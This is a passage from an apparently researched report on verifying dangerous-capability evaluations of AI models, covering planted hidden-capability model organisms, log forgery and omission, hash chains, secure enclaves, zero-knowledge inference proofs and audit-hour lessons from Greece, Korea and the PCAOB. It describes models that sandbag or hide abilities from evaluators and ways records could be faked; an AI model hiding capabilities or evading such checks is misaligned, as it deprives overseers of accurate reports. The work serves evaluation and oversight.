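Researchers are trying to build better planted models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that such a model should reliably show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce natural-looking text and internal activity. Some earlier studies in its table reported only whether the behaviour was present. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) focuses on models that don't reveal hard software vulnerabilities even under elicitation. However, the original model could not reliably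 find those vulnerabilities either, a difficulty that any control would face. If the organisers haven't confirmed that a model has the ability, the evaluator may not be at fault for missing it.

The test can also use a capability that nobody planted. If one evaluator has got a new model to complete a dangerous task but has not yet published the result, someone could ask a second evaluator, who would not know about the result, to test the same model.

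### Evaluators who recognise the test

An evaluator that spots a control can assign its best people to it, then go back to its usual habits. Airport screeners sometimes notice that a threat image looks artificial, for instance because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 professional screeners examine 600 of these images, about one in six of which had such a flaw. Poorly aligned threats were easier to find, but without them the airport's overall miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

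An AI model would be much easier to recognise as a control if it arrived outside the usual schedule or had strange habits like Baobab's. To disguise it properly, a developer would have to plant the ability in a version of its own forthcoming model and offer it through the normal interface. If evaluators knew that this sometimes happened but not when, they would have a reason to try hard every time, which is the benefit the aviation officials intended.

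A control disguised as a real test takes up part of an already short testing window. In the final sandbagging game, the blue team's 240 person-hours would occupy three people for two working weeks. An announced control can take place at a quieter time and still sets a rough upper limit on the team's ordinary performance, because a team that misses an ability when it has assigned its best staff and knows it is being watched is unlikely to do better in an ordinary week.

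Controls also become less useful as evaluators grow familiar with them. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least a tenth of its threat images every year. UK AISI and its partners have published their planted models, so any evaluator can now practise on Cedar and Oak, and finding the hidden capabilities in those models would no longer be strong evidence of an evaluator's skill.

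### Skill in one field

How well an evaluator finds planted chemistry abilities is weak evidence of how well it finds hacking abilities. Suppose the 12 finds out of 20 consist of all ten planted chemistry abilities and two of ten planted hacking abilities. The detection rate would be 100% for chemistry (95% interval about 69% to 100%) and 20% for hacking (3% to 56%), so the overall rate of 60% would describe neither field.

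The blue team's record was similarly uneven, since it caught Cedar but missed Oak, which hid its ability only on tasks that use tools.

The obvious remedy is to plant abilities in each field and report the results separately. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends that airports use a large library of threats that represents the items screeners have to find. An equivalent for AI would be expensive. With twenty planted abilities in each of four fields, for example, someone would have to build, check and keep secret 80 abilities. Some skills, such as noticing that a tool is broken, would carry over between fields, but nobody has measured how much.

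### When someone later gets more from the same model

Sometimes a control becomes available only after release, when somebody gets a much higher score from a model than the original evaluator did. Hofstätter and colleagues note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out previously hidden abilities in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. If the weights and the tasks are the same, the model did not become more capable, so better elicitation is the most likely explanation, setting aside chance and differences in scoring. In 2024, results with Google's Naptime scaffold showed in much this way that Meta's scores were too low.

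Some of these shortfalls are clearly avoidable. OpenAI cites UK AISI's simulated network attacks, where raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million could have paid for longer runs at the time. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a "measurement failure".

Blaming an evaluator for missing improvements that depend on newer methods would be unfair. Suppose an evaluator reports a score of 10%, and two years later another team gets 50% from the same model. A third team could repeat the test using only the tools, published methods and typical budgets of the original date. If it gets 18%, the original evaluator missed about 8 percentage points that it could have found, and the other 32 came from later progress.

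Such a rerun is difficult, partly because people may disagree about whether a technique counts as available if it had appeared in only one obscure paper. The third team should not know which method produced the 50%, because it would then know where to look. Developers also withdraw old models, so reruns are much easier for models with public weights. If the model can search the web, it may find solutions that people have published since the first test. If the later team fine-tuned the model, the training may have added the ability.

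A released model that now scores 50% is equally dangerous whether or not anyone could have foreseen the score, so the developer should reconsider its safeguards regardless of who is to blame.

People experiment heavily with popular models and ignore others, so an evaluator of obscure models could go years without a correction. Punishing evaluators whenever someone later improves on their results would therefore discourage them from testing popular models.

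Evaluators could instead commit to a forecast of how much performance could still be improved. METR suggests they state that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and this statement could include a number, such as "no more than 20% with methods that are public today". A later team could then test the forecast using only methods that were public when it was made. If an evaluator's forecasts were repeatedly too low, they would be a record of under-elicitation that later advances could not explain.

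## How to check that a record is true and complete

The weakest evidence for an effort record is the evaluator's own statement, such as "we made 355 runs with a budget of 50 million tokens each". It proves only that somebody was willing to sign the claim. That has some value if the signer would lose money or a licence for lying, but an outsider who wants stronger proof needs evidence that would look different if the claim were false.

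### Logs and a second set of books

Full logs are the next step up. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep task logs of everything the tested model read, wrote and did, and judge logs of the same for any language model that graded the answers. Evaluators should also record the model version, the company that served it, the settings, and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the test's code, and label each log as a debugging, development or final test run.

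The label is easy to abuse. If the model succeeds once in the final test, an evaluator can relabel that run "debugging" and leave it out of the score without changing the transcript. Evaluators should therefore assign the label before the run starts.

A log alone is weak evidence of where it came from, because the evaluator can edit it. Forging a long transcript used to be laborious, since the commands, outputs, timestamps and token counts all have to agree, but someone can now ask a language model to write the transcript of a failed attack. Logs are much more convincing when a second party holds a record to compare them with.

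For an outside evaluator, that second party is usually the developer, whose servers count tokens independently. Suppose the evaluator's 355 logs average 40 million tokens, or 14.2 billion in all, but the developer billed for 17 billion. The 2.8 billion tokens missing from the logs are enough for 70 more runs. The evaluator may have used them for debugging and tuning, in which case it should have those logs too. If the logs contain more tokens than the developer billed for, the evaluator may have invented some runs.

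Usage records can also be false. Customers have to trust AI providers to report token use honestly and to run the advertised model. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses cryptographic checks on a small share of requests to detect overbilling and substituted models. But even an accurate bill does not show whether the token count was padded with useless tokens. And when a developer tests its own model, it keeps both the provider's records and the tester's, so comparing them is not an independent check.

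### Fixing the plan and the files in advance

Preregistration means committing to a plan before collecting data. The Network considers it best practice and describes it as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments and draft reports before evaluators start setting up the model. A registered plan proves what the evaluator intended on the date it was registered, so a reader can see whether the definition of success changed after the results came in.

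Elicitation is hard to plan fully in advance because evaluators have to respond to the failures they find. A sensible plan would leave the prompts open but fix the final tasks, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the stopping conditions. A single public register is better than registering plans privately, because an evaluator could otherwise register several plans with different people and later show only the convenient one.

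Plans and logs often contain material that nobody should publish. An evaluator can instead publish a file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

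A file's fingerprint, deposited by the evaluator on 1 March, proves that the file existed in exactly that form by that date, but not that the results in it are real. The fingerprint is useful when the evaluator deposits it before anyone knows the results, because the evaluator cannot then tailor the test plan to the score.

Separate fingerprints don't show whether a file is missing, but a hash chain can. Each log's fingerprint covers both the log itself and the fingerprint before it:

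hᵢ = H(logᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

H is the hash function. With invented fingerprints, much shorter than real ones, five runs might look like this:

| Run | Result | What the evaluator hashes | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | Log 1 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Failure | Log 2 and 7c1e | b05a |
| 3 | Success | Log 3 and b05a | 42f9 |
| 4 | Failure | Log 4 and 42f9 | e8d3 |
| 5 | Failure | Log 5 and e8d3 | 1a67 |

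Suppose the evaluator deletes run 3 to report a null result. Run 4's fingerprint depends on run 3's, 42f9, which no remaining log produces, so the chain breaks. The evaluator could repair it by hashing log 4 with run 2's fingerprint, b05a, and then recalculating run 5, but the chain would end in a different fingerprint, perhaps 5bb2. A regulator who already holds the original final fingerprint, 1a67, would notice the change.

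The chain therefore protects only what the evaluator has already deposited. An evaluator who sends the regulator one fingerprint at the end of the month can rewrite that month's records before sending it. It would be better to deposit a fingerprint as each run begins, with the run's task and settings. If the evaluator then discards an unwelcome success, the regulator still has an opening entry with no matching result.

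### The run that nobody logged

These checks protect only the runs that enter the log. Suppose an evaluator runs one task 200 times with logging off and gets 10 successes, then enters only the 190 failures in the chain, as if there were no other runs. Every fingerprint matches and every transcript is genuine. By the zero-success formula, 190 failures rule out a success rate above about 1.6% per run, yet the model succeeded in 5% of the 200 runs.

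Completeness is harder to prove than truth because an outsider can check each existing log but cannot inspect one that the evaluator never made.

The main way to catch runs missing from a record is to allow access to the model only through a metered endpoint, a server that someone other than the evaluator operates and that counts every request and its tokens. If an evaluator made 200 runs of 40 million tokens each but logged only 190, the meter would show 8 billion tokens and the logs only 7.6 billion. The evaluator would have to explain the other 400 million.

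A plan can also let a checker confirm that a defined set of runs is complete. Suppose the regulator assigns each of 355 final runs a number, a task and a random seed, which determines the model's random choices. An evaluator who submits 345 logs then has to account for ten specific runs. The plan also needs a rule for crashes, because an evaluator could easily hide a successful run by claiming that the server failed. These checks don't cover runs outside the plan.

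A meter can miss runs, because anyone with a copy of the weights, including the developer, can run the model elsewhere. An evaluator could also experiment on a nearly identical earlier version, find which prompt brings out the dangerous ability, and avoid that prompt in the metered test, so that the final logs would be true and complete but still misleading.

Physical measurements might narrow the gap. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a workshop on verifying AI development, mentions analog sensors alongside cryptographic methods. A sensor could in principle show that a cluster drew full power on a night with no logged runs. It would be much harder to tell from the power draw whether the machines were running a secret test or serving customers.

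### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated and encrypted part of the machine that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip signs a statement of which software it loaded, called an attestation, with a key that never leaves the chip. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety tests like this:

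1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and data.
2. The enclave starts, and its attestation shows both sides what software it is running.
3. The developer sends in the model and the auditor sends in the test, each encrypted so that only the enclave can read it.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the data.
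5. It publishes the statement in a public log, so that users can later check whether they are talking to the tested model.

Neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other, and the result is tied to one specific model and test. A transcript and a bill can't establish that link by themselves.

The prototype was slow. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, on ordinary processors, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. At 1.84 tokens a second, it would take 15 hours to write 100,000 tokens, versus about eight minutes on the graphics processor (GPU) used for comparison. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but in their price table 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The 21.7 figure matches the ratio for the same kind of processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect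 enclaves on GPUs to cut the overhead to perhaps five times.

The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the GPU version. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the checking method would therefore cause under-elicitation. A regulator who insisted on this kind of enclave would get a better-documented score, but it would probably be too low.

Readers also have to trust the company that makes the secure hardware. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks on such hardware that use side channels, malicious interrupts and tricks with memory addresses. Running the test on several vendors' hardware would let readers choose whom to trust, but a single broken enclave could then leak the model or the questions. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial-of-service attacks from their threat model, so it doesn't cover an operator who cuts the connection before the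 enclave can publish an unwelcome result.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they carried out a computation correctly without revealing its private inputs. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It then attaches to each answer a proof that weights with this fingerprint produce this answer to this question. The reader can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a hardware vendor.

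*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to benchmark scores. Its system can handle many kinds of model, but needed 2,781 seconds to prove one token from a language model with only 250,000 parameters. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take 77 hours unless several machines shared the work. The paper therefore suggests publishing answers immediately and proving only those that somebody challenges. This weakens the guarantee slightly, because a later proof shows only that the developer has a model that can give the answer, not that this model gave it at the time.

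Proofs have since come to require far less computation. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that it tested on Meta's 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), outside evaluators currently cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company serves, and FlashProve offers a way to check. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), presented the same month, describes a system for smaller models that proves a whole reply, including the random choice of each token.

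| | South and colleagues | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language model | 250,000 parameters | 400 billion, of which about 17 billion work on any one token | 32 billion |
| Cost of proving | 2,781 seconds per token | 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary use | 41 to 50 times the time of ordinary use; 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 2.69 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
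| Longest text | Proves each token separately | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

If proving made a $10 hacking run 45 times as expensive, 355 runs would cost about $160,000, which a frontier developer could afford. The limit on text length is a bigger obstacle. In the earlier example, a hacking run's record reached 200,000 tokens after 100 turns, about 12 times the longest text that Sable has proved. The start-up Attestable, which launched in August, also declared a limit of about 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports proving an entire run of a coding assistant in under 100 seconds, so proving agent runs is possible in principle, but the figure for one run doesn't show how proving time grows with longer runs and larger models.

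The proofs also cover a slightly different model, because FlashProve and Sable replace the usual decimal arithmetic with whole numbers so that every step has exactly one correct result. Sable's version chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions on one text collection, and its versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on short benchmarks. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choices of FlashProve's version all the way through. An evaluator therefore can't add exact proofs to existing logs of the ordinary model. It would have to run the dangerous capability evaluation on the whole-number version, and nobody has shown how small differences affect an attack with hundreds of steps.

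FlashProve's usual setting proves only one token per request. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), FlashProve also handles only one type of model and covers deterministic output, not random sampling.

Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider hashes all the intermediate values of a computation and then reveals some of them for a spot check. Committing to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, while an earlier zero-knowledge system needed 388 seconds for its proof. In *Maverick* (2026), the customer's computer checks the server's arithmetic as the answer arrives, which adds no work for the server. That would help an evaluator who suspects the developer has supplied a weaker model, but it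 does less for a regulator who wants to know afterwards what the evaluator did.

### Evidence of fine-tuning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of the same name for documenting training. It requires whoever trains a model to save copies of its weights at intervals, along with the training data for each step and the settings. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes the purpose as showing that someone "spent the effort to train" the model, which is close to what a reader wants to know about fine-tuning.

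The verifier repeats some of the steps. As *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) sets out the test, a step from weights θᵢ to θᵢ₊₁ on data xᵢ passes if

d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε.

Here g is the training rule, d measures the distance between two sets of weights, and ε is the tolerance. The check needs a tolerance because repeating the same training step on different hardware rarely gives exactly the same numbers.

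This method is not secure against a determined cheat. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) presents ways to forge the logs that work across different verification settings and take a fraction of the computation earlier attacks needed. It concludes that nobody can build a provably robust check without a better theory of how neural networks learn. Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually replace this method. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving a training challenge of 512 tokens takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for models from 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, though committing to the weights takes about two more minutes per billion parameters.

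An evaluator could train with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) so low that the weights hardly move. Every step would be genuine and the record would pass even a perfect check, but the training could not have brought out a hidden ability.

### Re-running a few logged tasks

A regulator with access to the same model can repeat part of the testing. Replaying the logged runs makes more sense than starting fresh ones, which will differ by chance. But replays can also differ, because tiny rounding differences can change a token and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking its top-scoring token, and produced 80 different outputs.

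One method feeds the logged text back into the model and checks, at each position, which token the model would have chosen with the same seed. More than 98% of these tokens matched the log. A verifier needs only 300 tokens to detect with high reliability that somebody used a version of the model compressed to 4 bits. An evaluator who made up a failed transcript would do badly on this test, because invented text would rarely match the model's choices.

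Other methods compare fingerprints of the model's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues warn that these show only that a model could have processed the text. Someone can write any text, run it through the model and record matching fingerprints. The seed prevents this only if the evaluator did not choose it, because an evaluator who chooses the seed could try different ones until the model failed.

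Checking a small random sample of logs catches widespread forgery, such as failure summaries made up across many runs, but misses most isolated changes. If only one log out of 355 recorded a success and an evaluator altered it, checking 20 logs at random would catch the change less than 6% of the time. When a critical task has a null result, a regulator should therefore replay every run of that task and sample the rest.

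### What perfect verification cannot add

In a hacking test, the model's choices depend on what its tools return, so it may well give up if a broken debugger returns an error every time. Replay would still confirm each token, an enclave would attest the result, and a zero-knowledge proof would pass, because the model did fail in this set-up. South and colleagues acknowledge that their attestations are "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

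In the earlier example of careless evaluators who invent records, perfect verification would lower the chance that a model with a null result has the ability from 8.1% to 5.9%. Proving that a token total is accurate would not change the reader's estimate if diligent and careless evaluators were equally likely to reach that total.

Proofs of computing are most useful for records that are already informative, such as a log of tuning changes with the score after each one. Verification can confirm that the first scaffold solved 4 tuning tasks and the final one solved 17, but determining whether a better team would have reached 30 requires expert judgment or a test with a planted capability.

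### Collusion and dangerous logs

A second record is a useful check only if whoever keeps it has different interests from whoever keeps the first. A developer that wants a null result and an evaluator that wants another contract could agree to leave the same ten runs out of both the bill and the log. Seeds and deposited fingerprints held by a regulator would make this harder, as would a meter that neither party controls.

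*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods when staff move between auditors and AI companies. It also defines four levels of assurance, of which only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. As of January 2026, it judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Even the highest level would not by itself expose a dishonest auditor, so the report also recommends a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

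The logs most worth checking are also the most dangerous to publish. A transcript that shows how a model nearly solved a step in making a pathogen could help someone finish it, and publishing the test questions would let future models train on them. Cryptography can hide both. In one design that South and colleagues describe, readers see only the final accuracy and a proof that it is correct, so they can't notice problems in the test itself, such as a broken debugger.

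Confidential review can partly verify sensitive records. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If the evaluator had already deposited fingerprints of its files, reviewers could also confirm that they were seeing the originals. The public would still have to trust the reviewers' judgement, and would have less reason to do so if the developer approved the published text, as OpenAI did under its contract with METR.

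For material too sensitive even for that, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that an AI system could produce summaries or analyses. But if the company chooses the system and writes its instructions, it could get a summary that omits the most important run. Reviewers should write the instructions themselves and test the system on logs where they have planted a successful run.

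## What financial auditing learned from recorded hours

Financial auditors have recorded their effort in hours for decades, and a few countries have given researchers enough of these records to test how well hours predict audit quality. In an audit, an outside accounting firm checks a company's financial statements and publishes its opinion on whether they are accurate. Investors see the opinion but not the work behind it, and careless and diligent auditors alike usually report that they found nothing seriously wrong.

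Accounting researchers define audit quality much as Kaur defines q₁, the chance of finding an ability where it exists. Kim and Jeong (2022), in *The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality*, trace the definition to a 1981 paper by DeAngelo, who defined audit quality as the combined probability that an auditor discovers a violation in the client's accounting and reports it. If an auditor discovers 80% of violations and reports half of those, the audit quality is 40%. Discovery depends on the auditor's skill and how much of the accounts they sample, while reporting depends on their independence from the client, who pays them.

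### Looking for errors that auditors missed

Nobody can observe that probability directly, so researchers look for signs of bad accounting in figures that an auditor has approved. The clearest sign is a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Many studies use abnormal accruals instead. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations brought in, which can arise when customers haven't paid yet. They depend partly on managers' estimates, which makes them a convenient way to inflate profit.

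A common method, the modified Jones model, predicts how large a company's accruals ought to be:

TA/A = β₁(1/A) + β₂(ΔS − ΔR)/A + β₃(E/A) + ε.

TA is total accruals, A is the company's total assets a year earlier, ΔS is the change in sales, ΔR is the change in what customers owe, and E is the value of buildings and equipment. Researchers estimate the three β values from data on many companies, and the remainder ε is the abnormal part. Suppose a company with assets of $100 million reports a profit of $12 million but brought in $5 million in cash. Its accruals are 7% of assets, and if the model predicts 4%, the abnormal part is 3% of assets.

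That would be unremarkable, since the median size of ε in Kim and Jeong's sample of Korean listed companies was 4.4% of assets. An unusual but honest contract can also produce a large ε, so the measure is weak evidence about any single audit and is useful only across large samples.

The largest early study of hours, *Audit effort and earnings management* (Caramanis and Lennox, 2008), used the hours worked on 9,738 audits in Greece between 1994 and 2002. When auditors worked fewer hours, abnormal accruals were more often positive than negative, and the positive ones were larger. Companies were also more likely to push their earnings up to avoid reporting a loss. Sloppy bookkeeping alone would produce errors in both directions, so fewer hours apparently gave managers more room to exaggerate earnings.

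Other studies also link more audit hours to better results. Kim and Jeong describe one by Deis and Giroux, who used official quality reviews of audits for the Texas education authorities from 1984 to 1989 and found better results where auditors had worked longer. *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Affect Audit Hours* reports that auditors in Italy worked more hours after companies adopted international accounting standards, and that more hours were associated with lower abnormal accruals.

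### Riskier clients get more hours

Auditors spend more time on clients they distrust. Kim and Jeong cite research by Bell and colleagues in which hours rose with the perceived risk of the client's business, and in which the extra time came from partners, managers and senior staff, not from juniors. This is sensible auditing, but it can make long audits look worse than short ones. An invented example shows how:

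| Client's risk | Hours per audit | Audits | Audits that missed a serious error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| Low | 2,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| High | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| High | 2,000 | 900 | 45 | 5% |

Doubling the hours halves the share of missed errors for both kinds of client. But a researcher who ignores risk would count 28 misses in the 1,000 short audits and 46 in the 1,000 long ones, and might conclude that longer audits are worse.

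Lobo and Zhao (2013), in *Relation between Audit Effort and Financial Report Misstatements*, argue that this problem helps explain why studies had failed to find what theory predicts, namely fewer restatements where auditors put in more effort. They also identify a distortion in the same direction that arises because auditors audit annual reports but not quarterly ones. A study that counts corrected quarterly reports as audit failures therefore attributes to auditors errors in accounts they never audited.

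The usual remedy is to compare clients that look equally risky. Kim and Jeong adjust for size, debt, profitability, earlier losses, industry and several other factors. These adjustments cover only the risk that researchers can see. For example, an auditor may have put in extra hours because the finance director kept avoiding questions. Caramanis and Lennox also tried to correct for the possibility that hours and earnings management affect each other, and their results held.

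Adjusting for risk can introduce bias. Some studies control for whether the client's accounts were wrong the year before. *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* points out that this mixes detected and undetected errors. Detecting an error raises the next audit fee, because the auditor does more work and revises its view of the client. The company will presumably also fix the error, so a higher fee would be associated with more accurate accounts even if the extra work achieved nothing.

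Lobo and Zhao, like most researchers who study American companies, had to infer audit effort from fees because audit hours aren't public in the United States. But a high fee may mean that the client bought a lenient auditor, or only that the audit took longer. Using Korean data, Lee and Choi found in *Abnormal audit fees and accounting quality* that the link between unusually high fees and poor accounts disappeared once they factored in hours.

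### Korea publishes hours, then sets a standard

From 2011 to 2014, the Korean Institute of Certified Public Accountants published average audit hours by industry and company size, with no penalty for departing from them. Kim and Jeong summarise two studies of what followed. Park and Cho found that hours rose, especially where they had been below the published average, and that abnormal accruals shrank. Shin and Jeong found that auditors moved towards the average every year, so publishing it also led those above it to keep cutting their hours.

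The cuts may have done little harm to audit quality. In Shin and Jeong's data, more hours were associated with significantly lower abnormal accruals only among audits with below-average hours, which is consistent with the diminishing returns from larger token budgets.

Publicly disclosed audit hours can also work as a signal. Lim and Mali's *Increasing audit effort through the public disclosure of audit hours* found that Korean companies with higher environmental, social and governance ratings bought more audit hours between 2011 and 2019. *Investor response to engagement quality review hours* (2024) reports that since 2014, audit reports have also had to disclose the hours spent on quality review, in which a senior auditor from outside the team checks its work.

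Standard hours became compulsory after an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding came to light in 2015. Parliament passed a revised audit law in September 2017, and in February 2019 the institute set standard hours for financial years beginning after 1 November 2018. It divided companies into 11 groups by factors such as size, stock-market listing and complexity. A company's standard could not fall below its previous year's hours or rise more than 50% above them, and the limit on increases was 30% in the first year for all but the largest companies. Companies that fell short of their standard risked having regulators choose their auditor.

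Asia Economy's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement* reports a Korean Accounting Association study in which the average audit rose from 1,526.9 hours in 2014–2018 to 2,049.8 hours in 2019–2021, an increase of 34%. Part of the increase came from added work, because the new law also required full audits of listed companies' internal controls, starting with the largest in 2019. The Big Four accounting firms' hourly rate also rose, from 71,800 to 99,500 won, according to Asia Economy's *Dimmed Accounting Reform*, and companies complained that fees had grown twice as fast as hours.

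The effect on quality is much less certain. Kim and Jeong compared 3,928 sets of annual accounts from 2018 and 2019 and found smaller abnormal accruals in the second year. This comparison can't separate the effect of the standard hours from everything else that changed between the two years. Kim and Jeong also found that companies with larger increases in hours improved more, but they had first removed the 984 of 1,936 companies whose abnormal accruals had grown. Among the remaining 952, hours rose by 14.34% on average. Without the companies that got worse, the test can't show how often extra hours failed to help.

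The Korean Accounting Association concluded that the link between audit hours and audit quality had strengthened under the new system. Companies replied that the association had found a tendency but no clear correlation. *Dimmed Accounting Reform* lists higher pay for accountants among the few effects that the analysis confirmed.

*The Effect of KICPA Audit Proficiency on Discretionary Accruals* (Kim and Lee, 2019) also describes a dispute over how to weight the hours of auditors at different levels. Kim and Jeong found that a rising share of work by senior auditors did not strengthen the effect of additional hours, which leaves the dispute unsettled. In January 2022 the institute revised the standard to reflect each company's circumstances more closely and dropped the automatic addition for auditing internal controls, as Park reports in *Hangonghoe Announces Revision of Standard Audit Hours*.

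### The American metrics

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies. On 21 November 2024 it adopted rules that would have required accounting firms to publish figures about their audits of larger listed companies. The PCAOB's *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024) lists eight areas that the figures would have covered: partner and manager involvement, workload, training, experience, industry experience, staff retention, the timing of audit hours and the firm's record of restatements.

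The board's figures included hours only as proportions, such as the share worked by partners and managers or the share worked before the client's year-end, and as the average working week of senior staff, not as a total. The board also avoided its earlier term "audit quality indicators", because nobody can directly measure professional scepticism or due care. It expected the figures to be most useful for spotting audits that looked unusual.

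The board dropped two proposals that bear closely on AI testing. One would have published the share of partners' and managers' time spent on the riskiest parts of an audit, which is a better indicator of quality than total hours. Accounting firms objected that they didn't track time so finely, that their view of the risks changes during an audit, and that software now does part of the work. The board decided that the figure might mislead readers and cost too much to collect. The other proposal would have published how often firms' own inspections found faults in their audits. One commenter warned that this would discourage firms from finding faults.

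The metrics never took effect. PCAOB rules need the approval of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the board withdrew these on 11 February 2025, according to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules* (2025), which gives no reason. The Trusted Professional's *PCAOB Withdraws Proposed Rules on Firm and Engagement Metrics* cites a Bloomberg Law report that the board wanted to be sure the SEC, by then under the Trump administration, would support the rules. According to The Accountant, auditors had urged the SEC to send the rules back, arguing that the board had not justified the need for them, and both projects stayed on the board's agenda. Investor groups had pressed for such data for years.

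### Hours that nobody worked, and hours that nobody recorded

Timesheets can understate or overstate the hours worked. Audit teams often work to a fixed fee and a budget of hours, so staff who run over may leave the extra time off their timesheets, a habit auditors call "eating time". The record then understates the effort, and the next year's team may get the same inadequate budget. A compulsory minimum tempts auditors to record hours that nobody worked. Kim and Jeong also raise the possibility that auditors might put in the required hours perfunctorily and improve nothing.

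Korean auditors with above-average hours reported fewer hours each year. They may have worked less or only recorded less, and the published totals don't show which. Any errors in the published hours carry over into studies that use them.

The PCAOB's workload figure would have made padding harder, though it had other purposes. It covered all the hours a senior auditor worked in a quarter, including administration and training. If a partner added 10 false hours to each of 12 audits over 13 weeks, their reported average week would be about nine hours longer, and the board regarded a heavy workload as a possible warning sign. The partner could report fewer training hours to compensate, but firms would have had to publish those too. AI evaluators could likewise report staff hours across all their projects at once, so that adding false hours to one test would mean raising the total or reporting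 fewer hours for other work.

### Applying this to AI tests

The problem of risky clients also arises in capability testing. UK AISI tests models more intensively when their first results look concerning, so the models with the most recorded hours will tend to be more dangerous. Anyone comparing effort across models would need to know how dangerous each model seemed before the extra testing began. Lobo and Zhao's point about quarterly reports also applies, since a hidden biological ability is little evidence of how diligently a team hired to test hacking did its work.

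Korea's published averages suggest a risk in publishing typical staff hours for dangerous capability evaluations. If most evaluators do too little, the average will be too low, and the best teams may reduce their hours to match it. A minimum based on what a test needs, like the one UK AISI plans for token budgets, would be a better benchmark. Korea's rule that the standard could not fall from one year to the next would suit AI testing badly, because better software can cut the hours needed without weakening the test.

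Audit researchers also have advantages that AI testing lacks. Restatements eventually expose some missed errors, although only those that somebody finds. Auditors follow common standards, so an hour spent checking invoices at one company resembles an hour spent at another, whereas evaluators may have to rebuild their scaffolds for each new model. Audits are also far more numerous than frontier model releases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the 5% and 10% miss rates for risky clients in the invented table, a study would need about 430 audits at each level of hours. The Greek study had thousands of audits, but AI developers release far too few frontier models each year for a comparable study.

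The PCAOB uses statistics but also inspects individual audits, usually the year after the auditor finished them. Its reports have historically come out at least a year after the inspection. That schedule would be far too slow for an AI model, but inspection doesn't need thousands of comparable cases.

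## What evaluation reports disclose and what rules require

The withdrawn American rules would have given investors the same few figures for every large audit. Readers of AI test reports have no common set of figures, because developers largely decide what their system cards describe. In 2025 researchers proposed a standard for what system cards should describe. European rules go further, but most of the evidence developers produce under them goes to a regulator rather than the public.

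### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for how a system card should describe a test. The first version covers only question sets and tasks in chemistry and biology, though they expect it to extend easily to hacking. Several of them work at METR and SecureBio, which run such tests themselves, and they consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. For each criterion, a card earns half a point if it gives a minimum set of facts and a full point if it adds further detail. Three criteria concern elicitation:

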